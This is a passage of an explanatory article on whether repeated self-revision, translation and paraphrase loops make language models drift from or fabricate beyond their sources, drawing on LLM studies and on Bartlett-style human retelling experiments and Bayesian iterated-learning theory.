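# Do repeated self-revision loops make language models fabricate?

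## What a revision loop is and what counts as fabrication

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives. In a revision loop, the model's output becomes the input for its next round of writing. Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy a paragraph, then to shorten the result, then to make it livelier is running a revision loop by hand. Other loops run automatically, as when a program has a model comment on its own draft and rewrite it. In most of these cases, the draft should reflect an outside source, such as an article, a data table or a set of search results. The worry is that small departures from the source accumulate over the rounds until the text contains unsupported claims.

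Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, set out the basic automatic cycle. One model does all the work under three different prompts, and its training stays as it was. With x for the task input, y for a draft and f for the feedback on that draft, the procedure is:

```
y[0] = model(drafting prompt, x)
for t = 0, 1, 2, ...
    f[t] = model(feedback prompt, x, y[t])
    if stop(f[t], t): return y[t]
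    y[t+1] = model(revision prompt, x, y[0], f[0], ..., y[t], f[t])
```

The stop test ends the loop either after a set number of rounds or based on a signal in the model's feedback, such as a score. Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four rounds. They wanted feedback to identify a specific phrase and propose a specific change. For example, when a slow program added the numbers from 1 to n one at a time, the model's feedback identified the brute-force method as the problem and proposed the formula n(n+1)/2, which the next draft used. Refined outputs did better on most of their tasks, but the study measured human preference and task scores, not faithfulness, which is how well the source supports the statements in a draft.

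### Kinds of loop

Revision loops differ in what each round should do to the text. Paraphrasing and polishing should preserve the meaning, so any new claim is an error. The same applies to translating a text into another language and back, which Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) did 100 times with short English documents in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*.

Elaboration is different because it is meant to add new material, so the question is where that material comes from. One revision prompt in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) supplies text retrieved from Wikipedia along with the answer, and asks the model to add necessary details in line with that text. (The stated aim is to make the answer "more plausible", which is not quite the same as better supported.) A dialogue example from Madaan and colleagues includes no such text. After a user mentions an interest in table tennis, the model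 gives a bland reply, notes in its feedback that the reply lacks information about the game, and adds in the next draft that the sport takes quick reflexes and good hand-eye coordination. The added detail is true and harmless, but it came from the model's training, not from the conversation. If asked for more detail about an obscure person, the model would also draw on its training, which would contain much less relevant information.

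The feedback in a revision loop can come from the model itself, as in the self-criticism that Self-Refine automates, or from a user. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied user-requested revision with deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports with citations. Simulated users asked for missing content or a different format. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), models carried out a series of editing jobs on working files, such as splitting an accounting ledger by category and then merging it again.

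The last kind is the least visible to users. An agent on a long task cannot keep everything it has read in its context, so it may take notes and rewrite them as it works. *MaxIM* (2026) deals with a similar process, incremental summarisation, in which a model updates a summary as more chunks of source text arrive.

### What the model receives at each round

Much depends on one design choice: whether the prompt at each round includes the source, or only the last draft. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, give the second arrangement a formal definition. With the model, the prompt and the settings held fixed, the next sentence is a draw from a probability distribution that depends on the current sentence and nothing earlier:

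s(t+1) ~ T( · | s(t) )

Later rounds cannot recover what an earlier round dropped. If round two removes the word "may", nothing in the draft given to round three shows that it was ever there. Later rounds can also keep an invented detail, because in the last draft it looks exactly like a detail from the source.

In the file-editing experiment of Laban and colleagues, each edit is a fresh session in which the model receives the current files but not the original ones. Self-Refine, by contrast, includes the task input and every earlier draft in the revision prompt. Chen and colleagues also give the model the user's question, all earlier reports and all feedback. The evidence for a research report is on web pages, though, so an agent that has every earlier draft but does not reopen those pages can rely only on its own earlier wording.

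Some systems have to drop the source because it is too long. A common way to summarise a book is to summarise each chunk, merge the summaries, then merge the merged ones. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, note that repeated merging can amplify errors. At each merge, they added passages from the original beside the summaries or used them in place of the summaries, and most of their faithfulness scores improved. Keeping source text in the model's input is called anchoring. *Aegix Pulse* (2026) tests a related idea by comparing a system that sees only the draft and the user's feedback with a version that also sees the original task and brand context. Much of that extra context concerns style and audience, so the comparison shows more about whether the system follows the brief than whether it gets facts right.

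### Five changes to keep apart

The following source sentence is invented, and so are the three drafts made from it.

| Version | Text | New in this version |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Okafor's 2019 survey of 412 nurses suggests that night shifts may worsen sleep, though only 38 per cent replied. | |
| Draft 1 | Okafor's 2019 survey of 412 nurses suggests that night shifts may worsen sleep. | Lost content |
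| Draft 2 | A 2019 survey of 412 doctors shows that night shifts worsen sleep. | Lost citation, altered content, changed certainty |
| Draft 3 | A 2019 survey of 412 doctors shows that night shifts worsen sleep, costing each of them 90 minutes a night. | Invented content |

Lost content is anything in the source that the draft leaves out, which here is the low response rate. Leaving it out adds no false statement, but it makes the finding look stronger than it is. A lost citation is a special case of lost content. The claim may still be right, but a reader cannot trace it without Okafor's name.

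Altered content gets a piece of the source wrong, as when the nurses become doctors, while invented content has no counterpart in the source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) makes much the same distinction. It uses "hallucination", the field's usual word for unsupported output, and calls the first kind intrinsic and the second extrinsic. Real loops produce both. In one chain that Mohamed and colleagues ran between English and Thai, a news item about a lorry that shed its load had become one about a bus by the tenth round trip, and by the fiftieth it included an explosion.

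A change in certainty is easier to overlook because every noun and number can stay the same. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, use the term "certainty distortion" for a change in how sure a claim sounds when the rewrite should have kept its meaning. In their opening example, a radiology report gives a lung disease as one possible explanation of a finding, but the model's paraphrase presents the disease as the cause.

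An unsupported claim is a statement that the source does not back. Fabrication is an unsupported claim presented as if it were established, such as an invented figure, event or citation. The 90 minutes in draft 3 are the clear case. The doctors arguably qualify too, but it is useful to count garbled details separately from made-up ones because the two can have different causes and remedies. Omissions alone are never fabrication. Drift is the change that accumulates over rounds, measured from the source rather than from the previous draft. Draft 3 differs from draft 2 in one respect and from the source in five.

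### Unsupported is not the same as false

An unsupported claim may be true. *FaithBench* (2024) gives the example of a passage that states that water has a smell. A summary of it that calls water odourless is unfaithful, even though water is odourless. Maynez and colleagues examined a summary that dated a London mayoral election to 2016, which was correct but appeared nowhere in the article. They thought such additions acceptable when they improve the summary and keep it accurate, and noted that the field had no agreed view.

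The stricter standard seems better for revision loops. Unless the system retrieves something new between rounds, true and false additions both come from the model's memory or a plausible guess, and a reader of the final draft cannot tell them apart. A study can still assess both where a claim came from and whether it is correct. *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) does this for answers about city districts, judging whether each claim could have come from the supplied brief and whether it is correct. It counts a correct claim from outside the brief as recall and an incorrect one as hallucination.

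Fluent prose isn't reliable evidence of accuracy either. One system in the 2020 study, given an article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor, produced a fluent sentence in which a UKIP leader called Nigel Goldsmith had won the mayoralty. A draft that has stopped changing can also still contain errors. Geng and colleagues had the model Llama 3.1 repeatedly rephrase "We begin with a prologue", always choosing the most likely next word. From the first round on, the output alternated between a story that commences with a prologue and a narrative that begins with one, and the "we" never returned. A text that the model returns unchanged, or nearly so, is called a fixed point, and it shows only that the model has no further edits to make.

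### Measuring faithfulness claim by claim

People tend to be lenient when they judge a text as a whole. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful, but Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, found that human verdicts on whole summaries often reflect the average quality of the sentences. On one benchmark, all five of their model judges flagged at least one sentence in 40 per cent of the summaries that people had passed as faithful. A manual check of 28 flagged sentences confirmed 22 as errors. On another benchmark, the share of such summaries was only 2 per cent.

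The standard answer is to split the text into small claims and check each one. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, gave the method its common form. A sentence is too large a unit, they argued: ChatGPT's sentences at the time held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40 per cent of the sentences mixed supported with unsupported ones. Their score for a text is

score = (number of claims that the chosen source supports) / (number of claims in the text)

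The evaluator chooses the source, so the score measures how well that source supports the claims, not whether they are true. Every claim has equal weight, and the method assumes that the source does not contradict itself. Current systems usually use models both to extract the claims and to check them. In *MaxIM*, for instance, one model writes out the claims as self-contained sentences, with names in place of pronouns, and another tests whether the source entails them.

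Draft 3 above makes five claims: the survey dates from 2019, it covered 412 people, they were doctors, night shifts worsen sleep, and the loss is 90 minutes a night. The source supports the first two, contradicts the third, and neither supports nor contradicts the fifth. The fourth leaves out the source's "may", so whether it counts as supported depends on how strict the checker is. The share of supported claims is therefore either 40 or 60 per cent.

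Draft 1 scores 100 per cent because the formula counts only the facts in the draft, not those missing from it, a limitation that Min and colleagues acknowledge. Detecting omissions requires a second count of how many facts in a reference text also appear in the draft. One of the metrics that Ou and Lapata use combines the two counts.

Checks can also miss changes to certainty and citations. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026) carefully defines "supported", "contradicted" and "not enough information", requiring entity, relation, value, polarity and time to match. It does not require degree of certainty to match, and its instructions for splitting an answer exclude hedges and citations. A check of this form could pass draft 2's "worsen". Chen and colleagues handle citations better by reporting both the share of cited claims that the cited pages support and the share of all claims that have such support. Suppose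 a report makes ten claims and cites sources for eight, all correctly. If a revision removes two citations, the first figure stays at 100 per cent while the second falls from 80 to 60.

### How this differs from model collapse

Revision loops are easy to confuse with model collapse, a better-known concern about models and their own output. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) define model collapse as a degenerative process in which text generated by one generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. Rare content disappears first, and later the outputs become less varied and bear little resemblance to the original data. In their language experiment, they repeatedly fine-tuned a small model on text from its predecessor. Performance fell, though only slightly when each generation kept a tenth of the original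 data. Later results are mixed. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) cites some work in which mixing real and generated data reduces or prevents collapse, and other work in which even a small share of generated data does serious harm.

The term "self-improvement" covers both methods that change the text and methods that change the model. *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024) includes both, with an update step that may alter either the response or the model. The revision loops discussed here alter only the response. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same through every round, so errors from earlier rounds don't carry over to a new session with the source in the prompt. Geng and colleagues add that the symptoms can also differ from those of model collapse, because repeated rewriting may either increase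 or reduce the variety of sentences. Findings about model collapse are therefore weak evidence about revision loops.

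## How stories change when people retell them

Psychologists have long studied what happens to a text when each new version starts from the one before. In the classic experiments, described in *Remembering* (1932), the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett asked British volunteers to read a short text and later reproduce it from memory. His best-known text was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American folk tale in which a party of warriors asks two young men to join a raid. One refuses. The other goes along, finds that he is among ghosts, returns home and dies at sunrise. People found such stories very hard to recall exactly, even after studying them repeatedly. According to LibreTexts' *Sir Frederick Bartlett's studies*, Bartlett suspected this was because the strange events did not fit their expectations of how a story should go.

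### Two ways of repeating a story

In Bartlett's method of repeated reproduction, one person reads the story and then recalls it several times, at intervals of minutes to weeks or longer. In serial reproduction, the original transmission chain, a second person reads the first person's recall and then recalls it for a third, and so on. Mesoudi and Whiten (2008), in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution*, compare serial reproduction to the children's game of telephone.

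Someone who recalls the same story repeatedly still has some memory of the original and of their earlier attempts. A loop like Self-Refine is the closest model equivalent because it keeps the task input and all earlier drafts in the prompt, although a prompt does not fade as a memory does. In serial reproduction, only the first person sees the original story and each later person retells the previous version, so it is more like a loop that passes on only the last draft.

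*Bartlett revisited* compares the two methods using lists of words in place of a story. People who study a list of related words often "recall" an associated word that was not on it. The number of genuine words stayed constant when the same person recalled the list repeatedly, but fell markedly along chains of people. The number of false words held steady under both methods, so they made up a growing share of what people recalled in the chains. Suppose someone recalls ten genuine words and two false ones, an accuracy of 83 per cent. If six genuine words are then lost and both false ones stay, accuracy falls to 67 per cent. The share of supported claims in a model's draft can fall for the same reason, without any new fabrication.

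### What happened to "The War of the Ghosts"

DePaul University's *War of the Ghosts* reproduces part of one participant's recall, collected by Bartlett 20 hours after the reading. The table compares it with the end of the original story, taken from Van Selst's (2013) lecture slides.

| Original | Recall after 20 hours |
|---|---|
| The young man fought alongside the ghosts. | The enemy were ghosts. |
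| The others said that he had taken a hit, but he did not feel sick. | Somebody got hurt, and the young man came home none the worse. |
| He told his whole story, fell quiet, and collapsed when the sun rose. | He collapsed at dawn, in the middle of telling his story. |
| His face became contorted. | (missing) |
| The people jumped up and cried. | The young man uttered a cry. |

The recall is fluent and recognisably the same story. Almost every error alters something in the original, and the participant made up very little from nothing. For example, the ghosts have changed sides, and the dying man now gives the cry that came from the onlookers. The changes are not trivial, though, because it is no longer clear that the man who dies is the man who was hurt, so the story no longer gives a cause for his death.

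Other participants made the story more familiar. Canoes became boats, and a seal hunt became a fishing trip. According to Schwartz's *Remembering Bartlett*, the "something black" that came out of the dying man's mouth became foam. One of the young men in the story excuses himself from the raid because of his relatives, and some participants, particularly men, added details to this excuse. Schwartz connects this with the men's own situation, as they were about to go to war.

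According to Mesoudi and Whiten, texts in the serial chains became much shorter and lost many details until only the gist remained. Supernatural events disappeared or gave way to familiar ones. Bartlett concluded that people seldom store an exact copy of what they read, but keep an overall impression and rebuild the rest around what they already know. His theory allows for both omission and invention, but he published sample recalls without totals, so his evidence can't show how common each was.

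### Later attempts to repeat the experiments

Bergman and Roediger noted in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?* (1999) that nobody had reproduced Bartlett's results on repeated recall in the decades since he published them, and that some who had tried doubted it was possible. They followed his procedure closely, using the same story and testing people after 15 minutes, a week and six months, and they did reproduce his results. In Van Selst's summary, people forgot more of the story over the delays, and also rationalised and distorted it.

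Timing may partly explain the earlier failures. In *Disparate Effects of Repeated Testing* (1992), Wheeler and Roediger had already examined why recall got worse with repeated testing in some experiments and better in others, and they attributed the difference mainly to the interval between tests. People tend to recall more on a second test if it soon follows the first, but they forget if the gap is long. Accounts therefore deteriorate because people lose access to the source, not because of repetition alone. This happens when memory fades or when the next person in a chain never saw the source.

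Recalling the story with a partner does not seem to prevent the changes either. In *Sociocultural mediators of remembering*, twenty people worked in pairs to recall "The War of the Ghosts" without access to the text, after 15 minutes and again after a week. They changed the story in much the same way as individuals had.

Recall is not always unreliable. Ost and Costall argue in *Misremembering Bartlett* that many psychologists credit Bartlett with the view that it is, when his actual view was more qualified. In his own retelling chains, folk tales survived better than any other kind of text. He thought this was because people know how a folk tale usually goes, which helps them reconstruct one.

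### Loss and invention in longer chains

Mesoudi and Whiten report that studies in the two decades after *Remembering*, including Gordon Allport and Leo Postman's 1947 work on rumour, largely supported Bartlett. As people passed material along a chain, it became more general and closer to what they already believed. Loss of detail was again the main change, but what remained also changed. In more recent chains, people also described everyday events in increasingly abstract terms, and descriptions of men and women moved towards gender stereotypes. Information about social relationships survives better than other information, so the losses are not random.

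Breithaupt, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Fact vs. Affect in the Telephone Game*, measured the losses on a larger scale. They wrote three short stories, each with seven possible endings, from dull to very surprising, and ran 285 chains of three people. Each person read a version, then retold it in their own words on a new screen. After three retellings, the texts were 77 per cent shorter and contained 23.5 per cent of the original details, or five to six out of 20 to 24. Most of the shortening came in the first retelling. In 30.7 per cent of the final versions, the event that resolved the story was missing entirely.

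Retellings preserved how surprising a story was better than they preserved its facts. Other participants rated how surprising each version was, and the ratings of the originals correlated strongly with those of the third retellings (between 0.69 and 0.93, depending on the story). The correlation was weaker but still positive among versions that had lost the key event (0.46, 0.15 and 0.43 for the three stories). Breithaupt and colleagues propose that people try to surprise their audience as much as they were surprised themselves, and will change the facts to do so, which would give them a motive to invent. However, the experiment counted only the original details that survived, not the new ones that appeared. The length and the number of details fell by nearly the same proportion, which suggests that people did not add much new material.

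Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, counted what people added when they passed on information. In each of 15 chains, the first person spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about triclosan, an antibacterial agent whose safety is disputed. That person then discussed it with a second, who discussed it with a third, and so on for up to ten people. The researchers identified 61 units of information in the conversations and tracked each one along the chains. In a chain that they present as typical, the first speaker mentioned 30 units. Only 13 of these reached the next conversation, and three reached the end of the chain, all distorted. Later speakers introduced seven new units, and two of those reached the end.

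People in this chain dropped far more than they added, but two of the five units in the final message had no basis in the first speaker's account. As with the word lists, a few additions matter more when little else is left. Losses were heaviest at the start, while the probability of a new unit appearing stayed roughly constant along the chain. The additions included personal anecdotes, some of which may have been true, so not every addition was necessarily a fabrication.

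Reassuring statements about triclosan also disappeared faster than alarming ones. According to the curves Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to their data, the tenth speaker made about 11 per cent as many reassuring statements as the first, but about 24 per cent as many alarming ones. Selective omission can therefore make a message more frightening even if nobody makes anything up. People who thought triclosan more dangerous tended to pass on a more alarming balance of statements, and listeners moved their views towards the message they heard.

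News stories change in a similar way. Melumad, Meyer and Kim (2021) studied what happens when people summarise one another's summaries of the news, using data from about 11,000 participants. Penn Today's *Facts fake news* reports the study's finding that people further from the original select among the facts, add their own interpretations and lean towards the negative. The American Marketing Association's *Playing the Broken Phone Game* (2022) also reports that factual detail declined as opinion increased. The opinions people added in these chains count as unsupported claims, although they are a different problem from invented figures or events.

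Across these experiments, people mostly lose content. They also alter much of what they keep, but invent comparatively little. Both the losses and the alterations bring the text closer to what the tellers expect or believe.

### Why chains drift towards what people expect

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, proved a result that helps explain this drift. In iterated learning, each learner learns from data that the previous learner produced. Griffiths and Kalish were studying languages passed from one generation to the next, but their proof does not depend on what people are learning, so it also covers versions of a story.

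Each learner in their model begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to every hypothesis before any evidence arrives. On receiving data d, the learner uses Bayes' rule to work out the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis h in the light of d:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)

The learner then chooses a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its posterior probability, and uses it to produce data for the next learner. If all learners share the same prior, the probability that a learner holds hypothesis h approaches the prior P(h) as the chain grows, whatever data the first learner received.

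The core of the proof is short. Suppose that, at some point in the chain, the probability of each hypothesis already equals its prior probability. Then the probability that the next learner holds h is

```
sum over d of  P(h | d) × P(d)
  = sum over d of  [P(d | h) × P(h) / P(d)] × P(d)
  = P(h) × sum over d of  P(d | h)
  = P(h)
```

The last step works because the probabilities of all possible data, given h, add up to 1. So once the chain reaches the prior, it stays there. Standard results about such chains show that it will get there from any starting point, as long as every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other and the chain does not cycle. Griffiths and Kalish also give the intuitive reason that the first message is a single piece of evidence, while the prior influences every learner.

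This can happen fast. Suppose a story exists in two versions, one with a canoe and one with a rowing boat. Before hearing it, every listener gives the rowing boat a probability of 0.8 and the canoe 0.2. Tellers pass on the version they believe 90 per cent of the time and the other version 10 per cent of the time. Listeners know this error rate.

The first teller believes the canoe version. If the listener hears "canoe", the canoe has a weight of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and the rowing boat a weight of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the listener accepts the canoe with probability 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69 per cent. If the teller slips and says "rowing boat", the listener still chooses the canoe with a probability of about 3 per cent. The canoe therefore survives the first retelling with probability 0.9 × 0.69 + 0.1 × 0.03, which is about 63 per cent. In general, its probability after n retellings is

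0.2 + 0.8 × 0.532^n

where 0.532 is one minus the two probabilities of switching versions, 0.374 from canoe to rowing boat and 0.094 in the other direction.

| Retellings | Chance of canoe if the story began with a canoe | Chance of canoe if it began with a rowing boat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 63% | 9% |
| 2 | 43% | 14% |
| 3 | 32% | 17% |
| 5 | 23% | 19% |
| Long run | 20% | 20% |

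The right-hand column shows that drift towards the prior does not always produce the most expected version. A story that began with a rowing boat ends up with a canoe one time in five, because listeners always thought a canoe possible. After enough retellings, the final version carries no information about the original.

Greater accuracy slows the drift but does not change where it ends, unless every retelling is perfect. If tellers are correct 99 per cent of the time, the canoe takes ten retellings to fall to 63 per cent, but it still eventually falls to 20 per cent.

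The result depends on how listeners choose between versions. If they always adopt the more probable one, they will believe whatever they hear in this example, since 69 per cent is more than half. Errors are then equally likely in both directions, so in the long run the canoe appears in 50 per cent of retellings rather than 20. But if tellers were right only 75 per cent of the time, a listener who heard "canoe" would consider it only 43 per cent probable and reject it, so the canoe would disappear at the first retelling. Griffiths and Kalish found that, for such learners, the outcome depends on the accuracy and amount of the information as well as on the prior.

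The basic prediction has some experimental support. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes a study by Kalish and colleagues in which people learned a mathematical relationship from examples, and the next person in the chain learned from their answers. Within one to four people, the chains settled on a rising straight line, whatever relationship they started with.

The theorem is about probabilities, so it does not imply that separate chains will end with the same text. The triclosan chains moved apart. At the first position, on average, 53 per cent of the units in one chain's message were missing from another's, and by the tenth position this had risen to 87 per cent. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* points out, however, that some folk tales have changed little over centuries, even though stories in laboratory chains degrade quickly. One explanation is that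 these tales have features that people find easy to remember and reproduce. A tale may have reached that form only after losing whatever was harder to pass on.

### How far the comparison with models goes

People in most of these experiments worked from memory, while a model usually has the previous text in its prompt and can copy names and numbers from it. The heavy losses in Bartlett's chains are therefore a poor guide to how much a model would lose.

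Drift also has causes other than forgetting. Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019), in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, ran chains in which people could see the text as they worked. Online workers started with 16 abstracts of medical papers, each about 2,000 characters long, and cut the text to 1,000 characters, then 500, 250, 125 and finally 64. Other workers shortened the original abstracts directly to each length. Comparing the two groups separates errors caused by repeated rewriting from those caused by having less space.

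The chains did worse than direct summaries of the same length, especially on the paper's conclusion, which they gave correctly about 25 percentage points less often. One chain began with a study that linked coffee to a higher risk of death until the researchers allowed for smoking and other factors, which reversed the link. The summaries gradually lost this qualification, and the last one contradicted the study's conclusion. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues graded whether each fact from the abstract was kept, lost or contradicted. They did not count claims with no counterpart in the abstract, so the experiment provides little evidence about outright invention.

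An intermediate draft can also help. Workers who started from the best summary of the previous round preserved most kinds of fact at least as well as those who worked directly from the abstract, though they preserved the conclusion less well. A clear 500-character summary may be easier to understand than a page of medical jargon.

Instructions also affect how much a text changes. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues chose not to run chains at a constant length because workers could have copied the text unchanged. A model told to paraphrase or improve a text must change something each round to comply. People often retell a story to entertain, which gives them a reason to embellish it. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* compares human retellings with ChatGPT's.

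The theorem of Griffiths and Kalish assumes that every learner has the same prior. A loop that uses the same model, prompt and settings at every round comes much closer to this assumption than a human chain does. People differ in what they know and believe, so they may push a story in different directions and partly offset one another, whereas a single model brings the same tendencies to every draft. This doesn't mean that the model samples from a Bayesian posterior, or that it will drift as far as the theorem predicts. The theorem also assumes that only the first learner sees the original data. If the source stays in the prompt, it influences every round along with the prior.

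## What happens when a language model rewrites its own rewriting

In the simplest revision loops, a model rephrases, translates, polishes or continues a text, then does the same to its own output, with no critic and no new evidence. Each round usually starts from the latest version alone, as in Bartlett's serial chains.

### Translating back and forth

The lorry story, to which a model added an explosion, comes from a large experiment by Mohamed and colleagues. They had models translate 450 English texts into another language and back 100 times. The texts were 100 to 200 words long and divided equally among news articles, book summaries and film scripts. The two main models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, were small for their time and are now several generations old, so the figures are mostly of historical interest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked the claims in the English versions against the original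 text using FActScore, which does not penalise omissions.

The share of supported claims fell with every language, slowly with French, German and Dutch and fastest with Thai. On average, it fell 2.5 to 5.5 times as fast with Thai as with French, depending on the model and the type of text. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the languages differed because the models had seen less text in some of them during training. When the text was translated through several languages, the share fell much faster than in a round trip through French, but only about as fast as in one through Thai with the same two models. In one version, each round went through French, Thai, Chinese and German before returning to English, with the two models taking turns at random. The original text supported only 5.4 per cent of the claims after ten rounds, and 4 per cent after 100. Almost all of the loss came in the first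 ten rounds, although these already involved 50 translations.

In the lorry story, a figure also stayed the same while its meaning changed. In the original, the falling load wrote off a £50,000 car. By the tenth round trip, the 50,000 was a fine in dollars, and by the fiftieth it was compensation. These changes altered an existing detail, whereas the explosion was invented. The score counts both as unsupported claims, so the averages do not show how much of the decline came from invention.

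Temperature and the wording of the prompt both made a clear difference. Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely next word. In a smaller test with 30 news items and French, the score at a temperature close to zero fell slightly in the first two rounds and hardly fell afterwards, while at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. A strict prompt that told the model not to add, omit or modify any detail preserved more than the standard one, which only asked it to keep the meaning and context.

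Using a second model did not reliably help. With French, a chain that switched at random between Llama and Mistral did slightly worse than either model alone. With Thai, it did better than Mistral but worse than Llama. The losses also occurred without translation. When the models rephrased 30 news items in English 100 times, with an instruction to preserve the full meaning, the share of supported claims fell steadily and had not clearly levelled off by the last round.

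### How much freedom the instruction gives

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) compared three instructions that give the model different amounts of freedom: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it to write a new one, or continue it. They started with 20 human-written texts and ran five chains of 50 rounds for each combination of text, instruction and model. The six models ranged from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o-mini, so these results also describe older models.

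At each round, they measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the text was. They wanted to know whether chains that start from different texts move towards the same values, which they call attractors. To find out, they fitted a straight line to each property:

final value = a + b × initial value

Texts that started far apart stay far apart if b is close to 1, but the starting text hardly affects the result if b is close to 0. The attractor is the value x that the line maps to itself, so x = a + bx. Solving for x gives x = a / (1 − b), and the attractor's strength is 1 − b.

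Suppose a is 12 and b is 0.25 for difficulty. A text that starts at 8 ends at 12 + 0.25 × 8 = 14, and one that starts at 20 ends at 17. The gap between them shrinks from 12 points to 3, and the attractor is 12 / 0.75 = 16.

The attraction was stronger when the instruction gave the model more freedom. It was strongest for continuing a text, weaker for taking inspiration from it and weakest for rephrasing it. Among the four properties, toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to almost nothing. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral tended to lengthen them. Results from the first round did not reliably predict later ones. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's at first, but after nine rounds Llama's was much less toxic.

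Perez and colleagues did not check claims against the original, so their study cannot show how much the models fabricated. Still, a model has to add something when it continues a text. That is harmless in a story, but if the text is a news report and the model has no further source, it has to make up what happened next.

A few words of instruction can affect how far a chain drifts. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), an audit of 576 studies that used language models to simulate human social behaviour, reran a 15-agent telephone game that a team led by Liu had published in 2025. Liu's team had told agents to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". Without those words, the message drifted from the original significantly faster, as measured by a score for similarity in meaning. *The PIMMUR Principles* attributes the high fidelity in the 2025 study to the accuracy instruction. A third group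 of agents, told to be as inaccurate as possible, did not differ significantly from the group given neither instruction, though the result was close enough to the usual threshold (p = 0.079) that a real difference remains possible.

The instruction is a flaw in the audit because it hides how the agents would behave without it. It is still an easy precaution for someone running a revision loop, and its benefit is consistent with that of the strict translation prompt. However, similarity in meaning is too coarse a measure to show whether the extra drift consisted of lost details or invented ones.

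### Fixed points and cycles

A chain can also stop changing or start repeating. If R is one round of rewriting with a given model and prompt, a text T is a fixed point when R(T) = T. In a two-cycle, R turns text A into text B and B back into A. If the model always picks the most likely next word, the same input should always give the same output. Once such a chain returns to an earlier draft, it must repeat the same steps forever, so it can no longer add new claims or restore lost ones that are missing from the repeated drafts.

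Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, found that two-cycles or near two-cycles are common. They had eight models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, paraphrase 1,000 English sentences 15 times in a row. They compared drafts by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, as a share of the text's length. Drafts tended to resemble the version from two rounds earlier. On a scale where 1 means every draft is identical to the one two rounds before, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83 and Llama 3 70B scored 0.60.

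In one example, the meaning of a sentence about the filibuster barely changes as the model rewrites it. In the original, the filibuster stops 51 senators from steamrolling the opposition. By the seventh round, it is a "safeguard" that stops them from "dominating" the minority. In the eighth, it is a "protection" that stops them from "overpowering" the minority. The ninth repeats the wording of the seventh with one extra word.

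Wang and colleagues attribute the cycles to the reversibility of paraphrasing. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, and a model asked to reword B may well produce A again. Over the rounds, consecutive drafts became easier for the model to predict from each other. Polishing, clarifying, making a text more formal and translating are also roughly reversible, and all produced similar cycles. Switching between models or prompts at random did not stop the cycles, and replacing 5 per cent of the text with synonyms after each round hardly weakened them.

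However, the procedure did favour repetition, because at each round the model generated ten candidates and only the most probable one went on to the next. Geng and colleagues compared always choosing the most likely word with ordinary random sampling. Without randomness, chains usually began repeating one wording or a short cycle of wordings within a few rounds. With sampling, they had GPT-4o-mini rephrase 150 opening sentences from each of three collections 500 times each, and it was still producing new wordings after hundreds of rounds.

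| | Film scripts | Book summaries | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of different sentences after 50 rounds | 24 | 24 | 31 |
| Average number of different sentences after 500 rounds | 104 | 106 | 163 |
| Chains that produced a new sentence in the last 50 rounds | 67% | 66% | 76% |

Most of the chains kept returning to a core of about ten sentences, though they occasionally produced others. When Geng and colleagues had the model rephrase whole paragraphs 50 times, individual sentences often recurred exactly, but complete paragraphs rarely did.

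A settled chain may or may not be faithful to the original. Llama 3.1's cycle, described earlier, permanently lost the "we" from "We begin with a prologue". Qwen 2.5 7B only replaced "begin" with "start" and then changed it back, so every other draft was identical to the original. A chain that keeps producing new wordings could still be faithful in every draft.

### Ten rounds of polishing with a newer model

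The best evidence that repeated revision can be harmless comes from Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*. They used GPT-5.5, which is much more capable than the models in the experiments above, to revise 50 abstracts from ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They had the model revise each abstract ten times, giving it only the title and the latest version each time. They instructed it to make the writing clearer, more concise and more coherent, but to preserve all technical content and numbers, add no new information, and leave a sentence alone if it was already as good as it could be.

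The edits soon died away. At temperature 0, the first revision changed 5.9 per cent of the text on average, and the tenth changed 0.03 per cent. At the default temperature, the size of the edit in round t, counting from zero, closely followed the curve

edit size = 0.0585 × e^(−0.923t) + 0.007

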